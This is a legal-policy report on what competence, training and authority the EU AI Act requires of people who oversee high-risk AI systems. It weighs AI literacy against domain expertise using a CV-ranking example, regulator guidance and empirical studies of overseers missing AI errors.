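# The competence and domain expertise required of human overseers under the EU AI Act

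## Who must appoint overseers and what the Act requires of them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for a larger group it calls high-risk, including many systems that rank job applicants, score borrowers or help to diagnose patients. One condition is that an organisation using a high-risk system must assign someone to oversee it. The Act has no single word for that person, so this report uses "overseer".

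An overseer must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", but the Act does not define those words. It is therefore unclear who is competent to oversee a system that assesses benefit claims, whether someone who understands AI well but knows nothing of disability benefits law, or a benefits lawyer who knows that law thoroughly but has no idea how the software reaches its answers. The answer affects whom an organisation may appoint, how it should train and test them, and what standard a regulator or court can use to judge the appointment.

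### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 of the Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's redline, sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU legislation listed in Annex I, and that legislation requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body) before the product goes on sale. Many medical devices meet this test. Second, a system can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Arthur Cox, another law firm, gives the areas covered by Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic practices.

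Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk classification. A system that only performs a narrow procedural task, or only improves work that a human has already finished, is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, as a tool that ranks candidates from their CVs usually does.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In the draft, the Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). According to Arthur Cox, the reasoning is that a reviewer changes neither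 the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it, and that the Act requires oversight because a system is high-risk. An employer therefore cannot argue that it owes nothing further because its recruiters always make the final decision.

### Provider and deployer

The Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee and the deployer to appoint those people. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. Typically, a software company is the provider, and the employer, bank or hospital that buys the product is the deployer.

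Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, perhaps without meaning to, when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. Data Protection Report gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent for sifting CVs. An employer that does this with a general-purpose chatbot has the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. It must work out what oversight the system needs, although the original supplier must normally help with documents and known failure modes.

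### Article 26(2), word by word

The deployer's central duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight of the system to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Those people must also have the support they need.

The duty is to *assign* oversight, so particular people must be responsible for it. An office where everyone can see the system's output and anyone might object has probably not assigned oversight to anyone. *Natural persons* means human beings, so a second AI system that checks the first may be useful but cannot fill the role. The sentence does not limit the choice to employees, and a contractor could serve.

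*Competence* and *training* stand side by side, and the sensible inference is that they differ. Training is something a person has received, and competence is what the person can do. A certificate of attendance is evidence of training, and if it were also enough for competence one of the two words would be idle. The verb matters too. The overseer must *have* these qualities, whereas an employer could satisfy a duty to offer courses even if nobody learned anything. (The Act's separate duty on AI literacy, in Article 4, is now of that weaker kind.)

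The word *necessary* does not specify a purpose. The natural reading is "necessary for oversight", which Article 14(2) says must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. On this reading, the standard depends on the system, so competence that suffices for overseeing a tool that sorts applications for warehouse jobs may fall far short for one that flags tumours.

*Authority* is the power to act on a doubt. A recruiter who spots a mistake but needs a director's signature to depart from the ranking is competent but lacks authority. *Support* is the vaguest of the four, and the Act gives no examples. It plausibly covers time to look at cases, access to the underlying file, and somebody to consult when a case lies outside the overseer's knowledge, though the last two are of little use to an overseer who has only forty seconds per application.

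Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures indicated by the provider. It may choose its people and arrange their work as it likes, but it must still meet the requirements of Article 26(2). For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match.

### A recruiter and a French degree

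Suppose a company in Dublin uses a tool that ranks CVs. A candidate from Lyon lists a *licence de droit*. In France a *licence* is a three-year university degree, but the tool classifies it as a permit, records that the candidate has no degree, and ranks her 140th out of 200. The software doesn't crash or show a warning, and her score of 38 out of 100 looks like any other low score.

This is a substantive error: an output that is wrong about the case although the system shows no sign of malfunction.

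The recruiter in charge has taken a good course on AI. She knows that ranking tools can reproduce the prejudices in old hiring data, and she watches how many women reach the shortlist. She has AI literacy, which Article 3(56) defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. But she has never dealt with French qualifications, so when she opens a file that lists a "licence" and is marked "no degree", she finds nothing to object to.

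A colleague who has recruited in France for ten years would see the mistake at once if he looked. He has domain expertise, meaning knowledge and practised judgment in the field that the output concerns, though he may never have heard of training data. But he may not think number 140 is worth opening, because the tool has been right all week. That would be automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. He could therefore miss the error despite his expertise, while she could miss it because knowing that the tool can be biased does not tell her what a *licence* is.

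### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14 approaches oversight from the provider's side. Under its first paragraph the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, or identify measures that the deployer is to carry out, or do both. The fourth paragraph, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

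- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", among other things;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, above all where the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help, for example, of whatever interpretation tools are available;
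- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The Dublin recruiter could have all five abilities and still reject the candidate from Lyon. She understands the tool's general limitations and monitors it, but the misread degree does not look like an anomaly. She is aware of automation bias, but point (b) mentions only awareness, and she could be aware of the tendency without resisting it. She can interpret the output, since she knows that 38 is a relative score, not a probability of success in the job. She is free to override the tool and knows where the stop button is, but she has no reason to do either.

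Point (c) is the most open to argument. To "correctly interpret" a score might mean understanding what kind of number it is or judging whether it is right for this person. The reference to interpretation tools suggests the first, narrower meaning, since such tools typically show which features moved a score. If a display showed the recruiter that "no degree" lowered the candidate's score by thirty points, she would at least know where to look, but she would not know that the entry is false.

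Read literally, none of the five points requires the overseer to be able to recognise that an output is wrong about the case. But Article 14(1) calls for *effective* oversight, and Article 14(2) ties it to protecting fundamental rights. If a qualified applicant loses a job because software misread her degree, an overseer who could not have noticed the error does little to protect her rights. An interface can't be expected to teach a recruiter the degree systems of twenty-seven countries, so the better reading is probably that the list describes what the provider can supply, and that Article 26(2) leaves the deployer to appoint someone who has the remaining competence.

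### What the provider owes the deployer

Most of what an overseer can learn about a particular system comes from its provider. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the provider must supply instructions for use. According to Osborne Clarke's redline, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. They must also describe the human oversight measures under Article 14, including the technical aids for interpreting outputs, and, where appropriate, cover the system's performance for particular groups of people and the input data it needs.

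If the provider tested the CV tool only on Irish and British CVs, the instructions should disclose that, and a deployer that reads them knows to send foreign qualifications to someone who understands them. If the provider never examined how the tool handles foreign qualifications, the deployer starts without that warning.

Article 9 adds a duty at the design stage by requiring the provider to run a risk management system. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first design out risks as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and then give deployers information and, "where appropriate", training. In reducing the risks of use, the provider must give due consideration to the deployer's technical knowledge, experience and education, "the training to be expected by the deployer", and the context in which the system will presumably operate. The clumsy phrase about training is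 best read as the training a provider can expect the deployer's staff to have.

The provider therefore has to make some assumptions about the overseer. A company that sells diagnostic software to radiologists can assume more expertise than one that sells to a general clinic. The Act does not expressly require the provider to publish these assumptions, which is a weakness, because a deployer cannot easily tell whether its staff meet them. But the provider shares responsibility for the human side of oversight with the deployer. Under Recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the provider identifies suitable oversight measures before the system reaches the market. In the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the passage on those measures also covers the people assigned to oversight.

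If a provider's instructions require a qualified radiologist to review each result, that requirement has legal force because Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with the instructions. A hospital that gave the task to an administrator would then risk breaching both Article 26(1) and Article 26(2). If the instructions did not specify who must review the results, the hospital would gain little protection, since Article 26(2) applies whatever the provider wrote.

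### When the duties apply

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. They will apply to high-risk systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

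Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the amending regulation applies that date to the type and model, so if one unit was lawfully sold before it, later units of the same design are also exempt. On that wording, a private employer that buys a ranking tool in 2029 has no duty under Article 26(2) to appoint a competent overseer for it if the tool was first sold in 2026 and hasn't changed. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

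By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules specifying where existing product legislation protects people well enough to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Article 26 is not among these, so a hospital must still appoint competent overseers for a medical device even if other rules replace some of the provider's duties under Article 14. Machinery is different because the European Parliament and Council moved it to Section B of Annex I, where neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies directly. The Commission is to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including human oversight, but the list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26. A factory may therefore have a machine designed for human oversight but no duty under the AI Act to choose a competent person to oversee it.

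The amending regulation did not change the wording of the oversight duties. Its list of changes omits Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26. The European Commission's online version of the Act, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, labels amended passages, and Article 14 has no such label. Article 26(2) is identical in the Commission's text from before the amendment and in Osborne Clarke's redline of 30 July. A change to Article 96 may matter more to deployers. It now also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, which could explain what "necessary competence" means.

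## Does "necessary competence" mean AI literacy or domain expertise?

Until the Commission issues those guidelines, deployers have to interpret "necessary competence" themselves. On the literacy reading, competence mainly means understanding AI and the system in use, so the Dublin recruiter who took the good AI course would qualify. On the expertise reading, overseers must know the field well enough to judge the output, which favours her colleague who recruited in France for ten years. On the task-based reading, a middle position, the competence required depends on which of the particular system's errors a person is supposed to catch, so neither recruiter is competent or incompetent in general.

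A deployer can buy a course that teaches its staff AI literacy within a month. Domain expertise usually takes years to acquire, and people who have it cost more to employ. Deployers therefore have a financial interest in reading "necessary competence" as AI literacy, and that reading also has real support in the text of the Act.

### The argument for AI literacy

The best evidence for the literacy reading is Recital 91, which states that overseers should have the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", as well as the training and authority "to properly fulfil those tasks". The recital mentions no other kind of knowledge. Article 3(56) also defines AI literacy, whereas the oversight provisions never use the term "domain expertise".

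The abilities listed in Article 14(4) also suggest that "necessary competence" means AI literacy, since most of them concern the system, including its limits, its output and its stop button. It would be a little odd if the Act required providers to enable these abilities but required deployers to find overseers with quite different ones.

The EU legislature has also explicitly required expertise elsewhere. Under Article 37(5) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must choose its data protection officer for professional qualities and, in particular, "expert knowledge" of data protection law and practice. Parliament and Council could have required expert knowledge of recruitment or radiology in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but did not. A deployer might add that Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources, and that a regulator would restrict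 that freedom by insisting on ten years' experience.

The European Commission's guidance also leans towards knowledge of the AI system rather than domain expertise. *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, says that the "human-in-the-loop" needs appropriate skills, "targeted as to the system they are using". It describes Article 26 as a duty to ensure that staff are trained well enough to handle the system and ensure human oversight. It sets no requirements for particular industries, such as finance and healthcare, but says an organisation should consider its sector when planning training.

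Among scholars, Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, gives literacy the largest role. The article mainly concerns software that predicts the outcomes of court cases. It treats literacy as varying with context and field, so a court or law firm has to assess its staff's abilities and build a curriculum around the risks of its own systems, such as bias and over-reliance. This requires much more than a general course on AI. But a court can assume legal expertise because its judges already have it, whereas a city council that gives a benefits tool to a newly hired clerk can't assume the clerk knows benefits law.

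All this shows that an overseer needs AI literacy, but the case that literacy is enough is weaker. The words "in particular" normally pick out one important member of a larger group. The GDPR provision on data protection officers uses the words this way, since professional qualities include more than expert knowledge. Recital 73, which covers the same overseers, refers to the competence, training and authority "to carry out that role" and doesn't mention literacy. Recitals are also not binding, and a deployer cannot use one to narrow the article it explains.

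The definition of AI literacy also fits professional judgment poorly. It covers the skills and knowledge of providers, deployers and *affected persons*, so a job applicant can be AI literate in the same sense as the employer who rejects her. In Recital 8 of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council suggested that the Commission and Member States could draw on two existing frameworks when they promote literacy, a digital competence framework for citizens and an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. Neither seems to describe the expertise a person would need to overrule a diagnosis.

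The Commission considered whether people with a degree or experience in AI development count as AI literate without further action, and answered "Normally yes", depending on the tool and their specific qualification. If competence meant only AI literacy, a machine-learning engineer who had never read a scan would normally be competent to oversee software that looks for tumours, once she had learned how the product works. It is hard to see how she would prevent or minimise risks to patients' health, which is the aim of oversight under Article 14(2).

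Article 26(3) leaves a hospital free to hire a radiologist, borrow one from another site or train a junior doctor, but this does not imply that the hospital can decide what competence is. It also preserves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law, so if a national law reserves a decision to doctors, the hospital must still give that decision to a doctor.

### The argument for domain expertise

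The expertise reading is based on the word "necessary" and on what an overseer does. To protect the candidate from Lyon, an overseer has to depart from the tool's ranking, and she needs a reason that concerns this candidate. Knowing that a *licence de droit* is a three-year degree gives her a reason to move the candidate from 140th place to 20th, but knowing only that ranking tools are sometimes biased does not. An overseer who never has reasons specific to a candidate can only accept every output or override a few more or less at random.

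Article 14(5), the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, gives this argument some textual support. As reproduced in a presentation published by the Council of Europe, it requires the two people to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", the same words as in Article 26(2). To confirm that a camera image and a database photograph show the same man, an officer must be good at comparing faces. With AI literacy, she might know that the system does badly in poor light, but she would still have to compare the two pictures herself. If "necessary competence" in Article 14(5) includes skill at the task, it should presumably include it in Article 26(2) too. The parallel isn't perfect, because verifying a match is a much narrower job than overseeing a system.

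Older data protection guidance is similar. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so organisations often want to show that a person was genuinely involved. The EU's national data protection authorities explained what this takes in guidelines known as WP251. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by the Spanish authority (AEPD), quotes them as saying that the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Competence here relates to the decision, so a reviewer could understand the software perfectly and still lack the competence to weigh the data in a benefits file.

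The word "competence" is ambiguous, though, because in EU law it often means legal power, as in "competent authority". If it meant that in WP251, the guidelines would require the same thing twice, that the reviewer has the power to change the outcome. The instruction to consider all the relevant data makes this reading less likely, since power alone does not help anyone evaluate a file. The problem hardly arises in Article 26(2), because Recital 91 treats literacy as part of competence, and literacy isn't a power.

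WP251 interprets the GDPR, so its standard may not fully carry over to the AI Act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, concerns whether a human was present in the decision chain, which a perfunctory click can satisfy, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether the human was an effective overseer. If a reviewer needs the competence to change a decision under the GDPR's less demanding rule, an overseer who checks individual decisions under the AI Act can hardly need less.

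Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and intervene to reduce risk substantially. They add that effective oversight requires overseers to be able to assess cases at least partly independently of the system. They do not choose between AI literacy and domain expertise, but their condition is hard to meet with literacy alone when the error concerns a single case. The Dublin recruiter, for example, has no independent way to check the tool's entry on the French degree.

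Levitina goes beyond both AI literacy and domain expertise in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, arguing that organisational measures and impact assessments should include criteria for the competence, knowledge and moral character of the people who intervene.

The most direct official support for reading "necessary competence" as domain expertise comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS wrote that some automated decisions are difficult or impossible to understand and challenge without expert knowledge, such as those of a system that looks for disease in MRI images or one that produces a credit score for a mortgage applicant. In such cases, effective oversight "might only be possible" if the overseer has expertise in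 the field, such as radiology or finance. The EDPS was drawing on interdisciplinary work by Sterz and colleagues (2024) on the conditions for effective oversight.

But that passage is qualified by "some" and "might", and the same paper describes a case in which expertise was not enough. Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, sometimes recommended unsafe ones. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, the tools or a sufficient understanding of the system's underlying processes to challenge it with confidence. The account doesn't separate these three causes, so we can't tell how much a better understanding of the system would have helped, but it shows that a deployer can appoint experts in the right field and still have weak oversight.

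The EDPS's second example is EPV-R, a tool that judges and police officers in the Basque Country use to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. They reportedly often had too little training to interpret the scores and were unsure how to use them in a decision. A judge can have years of experience with violent offenders and still not know what a risk score measures or how often it is wrong.

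Experts who look at one case at a time will also miss some errors. Suppose the CV tool places women ten positions lower than equally qualified men. Each ranking may look defensible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. Finding it requires some statistics and a reason to suspect the tool, and knowledge of French degrees would not help. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer can do the job without taking part in every decision. An overseer who watches for patterns may need less knowledge of the individual files than a reviewer who signs off each one.

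### Matching competence to the errors

The task-based reading accounts for these cases better than either alternative. On this reading, "necessary" means necessary for the tasks that Recital 91 mentions, and the content of those tasks comes from Article 14. A deployer would first identify the errors that could harm people and that the overseer is responsible for catching, then determine what a person must know to notice and act on them.

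The answer differs a great deal between systems. Annex III covers software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during exams. If the software flags a student who bent down to pick up a pen, almost any attentive adult who watches the recording can see the mistake. The overseer needs to know the exam rules, how often the software raises false alarms and how much the accusation could harm the student, but she doesn't need a degree in education. A tool that assesses disability benefit claims, however, can be wrong because it applied the wrong legal test to a rare condition, and only someone who knows the correct test can notice the error.

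Overseers in both examples need AI literacy, so Recital 91 still serves to set a minimum for every overseer. The errors determine what else an overseer needs. This also explains why the legislature named literacy and no particular field. A regulation that covers border control, exams and credit could hardly list the expertise required for each, but all of them require literacy.

EDPS guidance fits this reading quite well. In its 2026 *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (automated decision-making), the EDPS advises tailoring oversight to the context and keeping it proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust arrangements for high-risk processing. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the EDPS also asks in the checklist whether the organisation has "trained and competent users". The 2025 paper lists training among the things an organisation should provide and, separately, expertise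 among the things an operator should have, much as Article 26(2) lists training and competence side by side.

One serious objection to the task-based reading is that it reduces legal certainty. A deployer can check whether an overseer attended a course or holds a licence to practise medicine, but it can't look up the errors that a new system will make. Another objection is that the standard invites hindsight, because after any harmful error a claimant can say that the overseer plainly lacked the competence necessary to catch it.

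A fair standard therefore has to depend on what the deployer could reasonably foresee when it appointed the overseer and while the system was running. Warnings can come from the provider's instructions for use or from the deployer's own experience. If the Dublin company had received three complaints from French applicants, it could no longer plausibly claim that problems with foreign degrees were unforeseeable. The overseer's failure to catch the first misreading would be weak evidence that the appointment was unlawful if neither the provider nor anyone in the trade had noticed that kind of error before.

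Requiring domain expertise places a practical burden on companies, and smaller firms will feel it most. Article 26(3) helps by letting a company organise the work so that foreign qualifications go to someone who understands them, so no single recruiter should need to know every country's degree system. If the company has no such person and can't find one, it may have to keep those applications out of the tool. Requiring only AI literacy would spare companies this burden, but the lack of expertise would then harm applicants who are wrongly rejected.

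### What changed in Article 4

The literacy reading has also become harder to defend because Parliament and Council weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy in the summer of 2026. The original Article 4, which applied from 2 February 2025, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operated or used AI systems on their behalf. Osborne Clarke's redline shows both the old and new texts.

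Recital 20 described the purpose of AI literacy modestly, as equipping people with "the necessary notions" to make informed decisions (quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy*, 2025). These notions may vary with the context, and the recital's examples include suitable ways to interpret a system's output.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing the AI literacy duty from companies. Its draft amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would only have required the Commission and Member States to encourage providers and deployers to provide a sufficient level of literacy. According to the explanatory memorandum, "training obligations for high-risk deployers remain". Parliament and Council chose a compromise, under which providers and deployers have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same groups of people since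 27 July 2026. They must still take account of each person's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use and the people affected. A new sentence states that this obligation does not require them to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

| | Article 4 before 27 July 2026 | Article 4 now | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI systems | All AI systems | High-risk systems |
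| People | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same | The people who oversee the system |
| Deployer's duty | Take measures to ensure literacy, to its best extent | Take measures to support the development of literacy | Assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Level for an individual | "Sufficient" | None guaranteed | Whatever the oversight requires |
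| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |

The wording of the amendment indicates that it does not relax the competence requirement for overseers. A deployer might argue otherwise, because Recital 91 explains competence in terms of AI literacy and the legislature has decided that nobody must guarantee anyone's literacy. However, the new sentence limits "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4(1). Article 26(2) is a separate obligation, which Parliament and Council left unchanged. Under Recital 91, overseers should also still have an "adequate level" of AI literacy.

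The reasons for the amendment do not apply to overseers. The legislature explained in Recital 8 that a stringent duty to ensure sufficient literacy would not suit all types of providers and deployers and would burden smaller enterprises in particular. That objection concerns a rule covering every organisation that uses any AI, including, for example, a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot. Article 26(2) covers only high-risk systems and the particular people who oversee them. Recital 8 does not mention overseers, so it would be strange to infer that the legislature meant to relax their standard.

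The Commission's remark about training obligations shows that it regarded the duties of high-risk deployers as separate from Article 4, even when it wanted to remove companies' duty under Article 4 entirely. But the remark comes from a memorandum on a draft that Parliament and Council changed, and they did not repeat it in Recital 8. The Commission also wrote "training", not "competence", so a supporter of the literacy reading could argue that it understands Article 26(2) as a duty that a course can satisfy. That argument relies heavily on one subordinate clause about something else.

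### Whether literacy training is evidence of competence

The old Article 4 gave deployers a weak argument for defending an appointment. A deployer could argue that the law required it to ensure sufficient literacy, that it had complied, and that its overseers were therefore competent, because competence meant literacy in particular. But Article 4 required companies to ensure literacy only "to their best extent", so a company could comply and still have staff who had learned little. The Commission had also said that Article 4 did not oblige companies to measure what employees know, and that an internal record of training was enough, without certificates.

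Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* dates those questions and answers to 7 May 2025, fourteen months before the amendment. The Commission's comments in them on a "sufficient level" describe a duty that no longer exists in that form. Its comments on Article 26, including that relying on the instructions for use isn't sufficient, are still of some use because the wording of Article 26(2) has not changed.

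A deployer can currently comply fully with Article 4 even if a given overseer has no particular level of AI literacy, so compliance is not evidence that she is competent. AI Campus, a German provider of online courses, says in *EU AI Act* (2026) that literacy measures remain mandatory but that organisations need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. It offers two free courses to support compliance, one introducing AI and the other covering the essentials of the AI Act. A recruiter could complete both, and her employer could reasonably count them towards Article 4, but neither course is about CV-ranking tools or foreign degrees.

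The training records may still be useful, provided the deployer relies on their content. Suppose the Dublin company has three documents about its recruiter. The first is a certificate for a two-hour online course, which shows only that she reached the end of it. The second is a marked test on how the ranking tool works, which is evidence of part of what Recital 91 requires. The third records a session in which she went through forty CVs that the tool had processed and found the ones it had misread. This is evidence of how she does the job itself, even if the company organised the session only to comply with Article 4.

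The EDPS's advice on training shows what a better record might contain. The EDPS recommends that operators learn how the system functions and what its limits are, see a sample of its errors, and know what actions they can take and what tools they have. They should also know the objective of their task, including whether to look harder for false positives or false negatives. Where a decision has no objectively right answer, they need criteria for judging whether it is good. Much of this is specific to the system, though the last two items begin to concern the substance of the decision. Even so, the EDPS treats field expertise as an additional matter, and an onboarding session can't teach expertise such as a radiologist's.

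A deployer that has done nothing to support AI literacy has breached Article 4, and a regulator might well doubt its overseers' competence. But the breach would not prove that a particular overseer is incompetent, since she may have learned about the system in an earlier job.

Until December 2027 the Dublin company has only the weaker duty under Article 4. It would do better to start recording now what each overseer can do with the system and the cases she handles than to collect certificates, which may not show the competence Article 26(2) requires.

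### No ruling yet

No authority has penalised a deployer for breaching Article 26(2), because the duty doesn't apply yet. National authorities could not enforce Article 4 until August 2026, and a decision under it would concern support for AI literacy, which is a different standard from an overseer's competence.

The EDPS's opinion may matter more than its cautious wording suggests. Under Article 3(48), the EDPS replaces the national authorities when an EU institution or agency uses an AI system. An EU agency that put someone without financial knowledge in charge of a credit-scoring system would therefore answer to a regulator that has already written that such oversight might not be effective. National authorities are free to disagree. WP251 and the Commission's forthcoming guidelines on Article 26 do not bind the courts either, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle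 the meaning of "necessary competence" for all Member States.

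## Working out which errors the overseer must be able to catch

A deployer has to appoint overseers long before the Court of Justice rules on what they must know. On the task-based reading, the deployer can work out most of what they must know by drawing up a competence profile, which lists the system's possible errors and the knowledge needed to catch each one.

### Listing the failures

Following the system from input to output helps identify these errors. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) divides recruitment software built on large language models into stages. The software first parses the CV, extracting facts such as degrees and dates from free text. It then converts those facts into lists of numbers, scores how closely they match the job description, and ranks the candidates into a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

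The error about the candidate from Lyon occurs at the parsing stage, so anyone who knows what a *licence* is can catch it by comparing her CV with the extracted record. Scoring errors are harder to find this way. Suppose the tool extracts every fact correctly but gives a candidate no credit for the six years she spent running her family's hotel. The record matches the CV, so only someone who knows the job can point out that the experience is relevant.

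For each failure on the list, the deployer asks how badly it could hurt someone, what sign of it the overseer would see, what she would have to know to understand that sign, and what she could then do. The question about signs is easy to forget. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that to monitor successfully, overseers must have access to the relevant information before they can notice and interpret it. If the CV tool shows only a score and hides the extracted record, the deployer should change the display before looking for a more knowledgeable recruiter.

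The deployer can start the list with the provider's instructions for use, then draw on complaints and a sample of old cases that experienced staff have rechecked. The sample matters most when the provider has built its product on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues warn that such a provider may not get the technical information it needs from that company, and that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system. No list will be complete, so the deployer will have to add new errors as they are found.

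### What each kind of failure requires

A system malfunctions when it stops working as it did in the provider's tests. An update might cut the link to applicants' documents, or the incoming data might change until the model no longer fits them, which engineers call drift. To catch a malfunction, an overseer must know what the system's normal output looks like, what its warnings mean and how to stop it. An expert in the field might notice a malfunction without this knowledge, because the outputs would start to look wrong to her.

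Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The experimenters lowered the system's accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them first judged each recording without the advice, and those unaided judgments did not get significantly worse, so the participants had not simply become worse at listening. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the experimenters asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

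Ten recordings are a small sample for detecting a decline, and nearly half the participants had no professional experience. But most participants missed the decline even though the system was wrong every time in the last block. A physician can use her medical knowledge to disagree with one output, but to recognise a malfunction she has to keep track of how often she disagrees. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to do this because they can use monitoring tools on all the cases at once.

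A system can also run normally on an input it wasn't designed for. Participants in the heart-sound experiment learned that the training data came from 1,500 people aged between 0 and 21. If a clinic used such a system on a woman of seventy, the system would not crash. A cardiologist might hear the murmur clearly, but she couldn't tell from the sound that the training data contained no older patients. She would have to know the system's limits. A technician who had read them could stop this case by checking the date of birth, but would need help with other limits. For example, if the instructions excluded patients with a particular valve defect, somebody would have to recognise that defect in the medical notes.

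Substantive errors can occur even on inputs the system was designed for, and the overseer needs to know the field to catch them. If she knows only the system, she may know that about one output in twenty is wrong, but not which one. Sometimes she needs to know the law as well. Suppose the CV tool lowers a candidate's score because of an eleven-month gap that was maternity leave. An engineer can see that the gap lowered the score, and a recruiter may think it reasonable to prefer continuous experience, but someone who knows EU equality law will recognise that less favourable treatment related to maternity leave is sex discrimination.

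A police officer checking a software transcript of an interview can play the recording and compare the two. If he knows the speaker's dialect, he can find a wrong word without understanding speech recognition. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, an article about such software, quotes a view held by some lawyers that humans can seldom second-guess a system's outputs, except for obvious failures and outliers. The transcription example suggests that this view is too pessimistic. Errors in hiring are harder to catch because there is no record of how well a rejected candidate would have done the job.

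Finally, even experts miss biased patterns when they read one file at a time, and whoever looks for these patterns needs statistics to tell them from chance. Suppose the tool shortlists 4 of 40 women (10%) and 9 of 60 men (15%). With so few applicants, that gap could easily be chance. If it shortlists 40 of 400 women and 90 of 600 men, the percentages are the same, but a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least this large only about twice in a hundred times.

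A statistician can work this out but can't say whether the gap is unlawful. Under EU equality law, a neutral practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it objectively. If the tool favours candidates with a certificate that more men hold, the answer depends on whether the job really requires the certificate, and someone who knows the work has to judge that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) also points out that fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. A tool that shortlists every certificate holder and nobody else treats equally qualified people alike but selects men and women at different rates. The deployer must tell its overseers which standard to apply, because overseers using different standards can reach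 opposite conclusions from the same figures.

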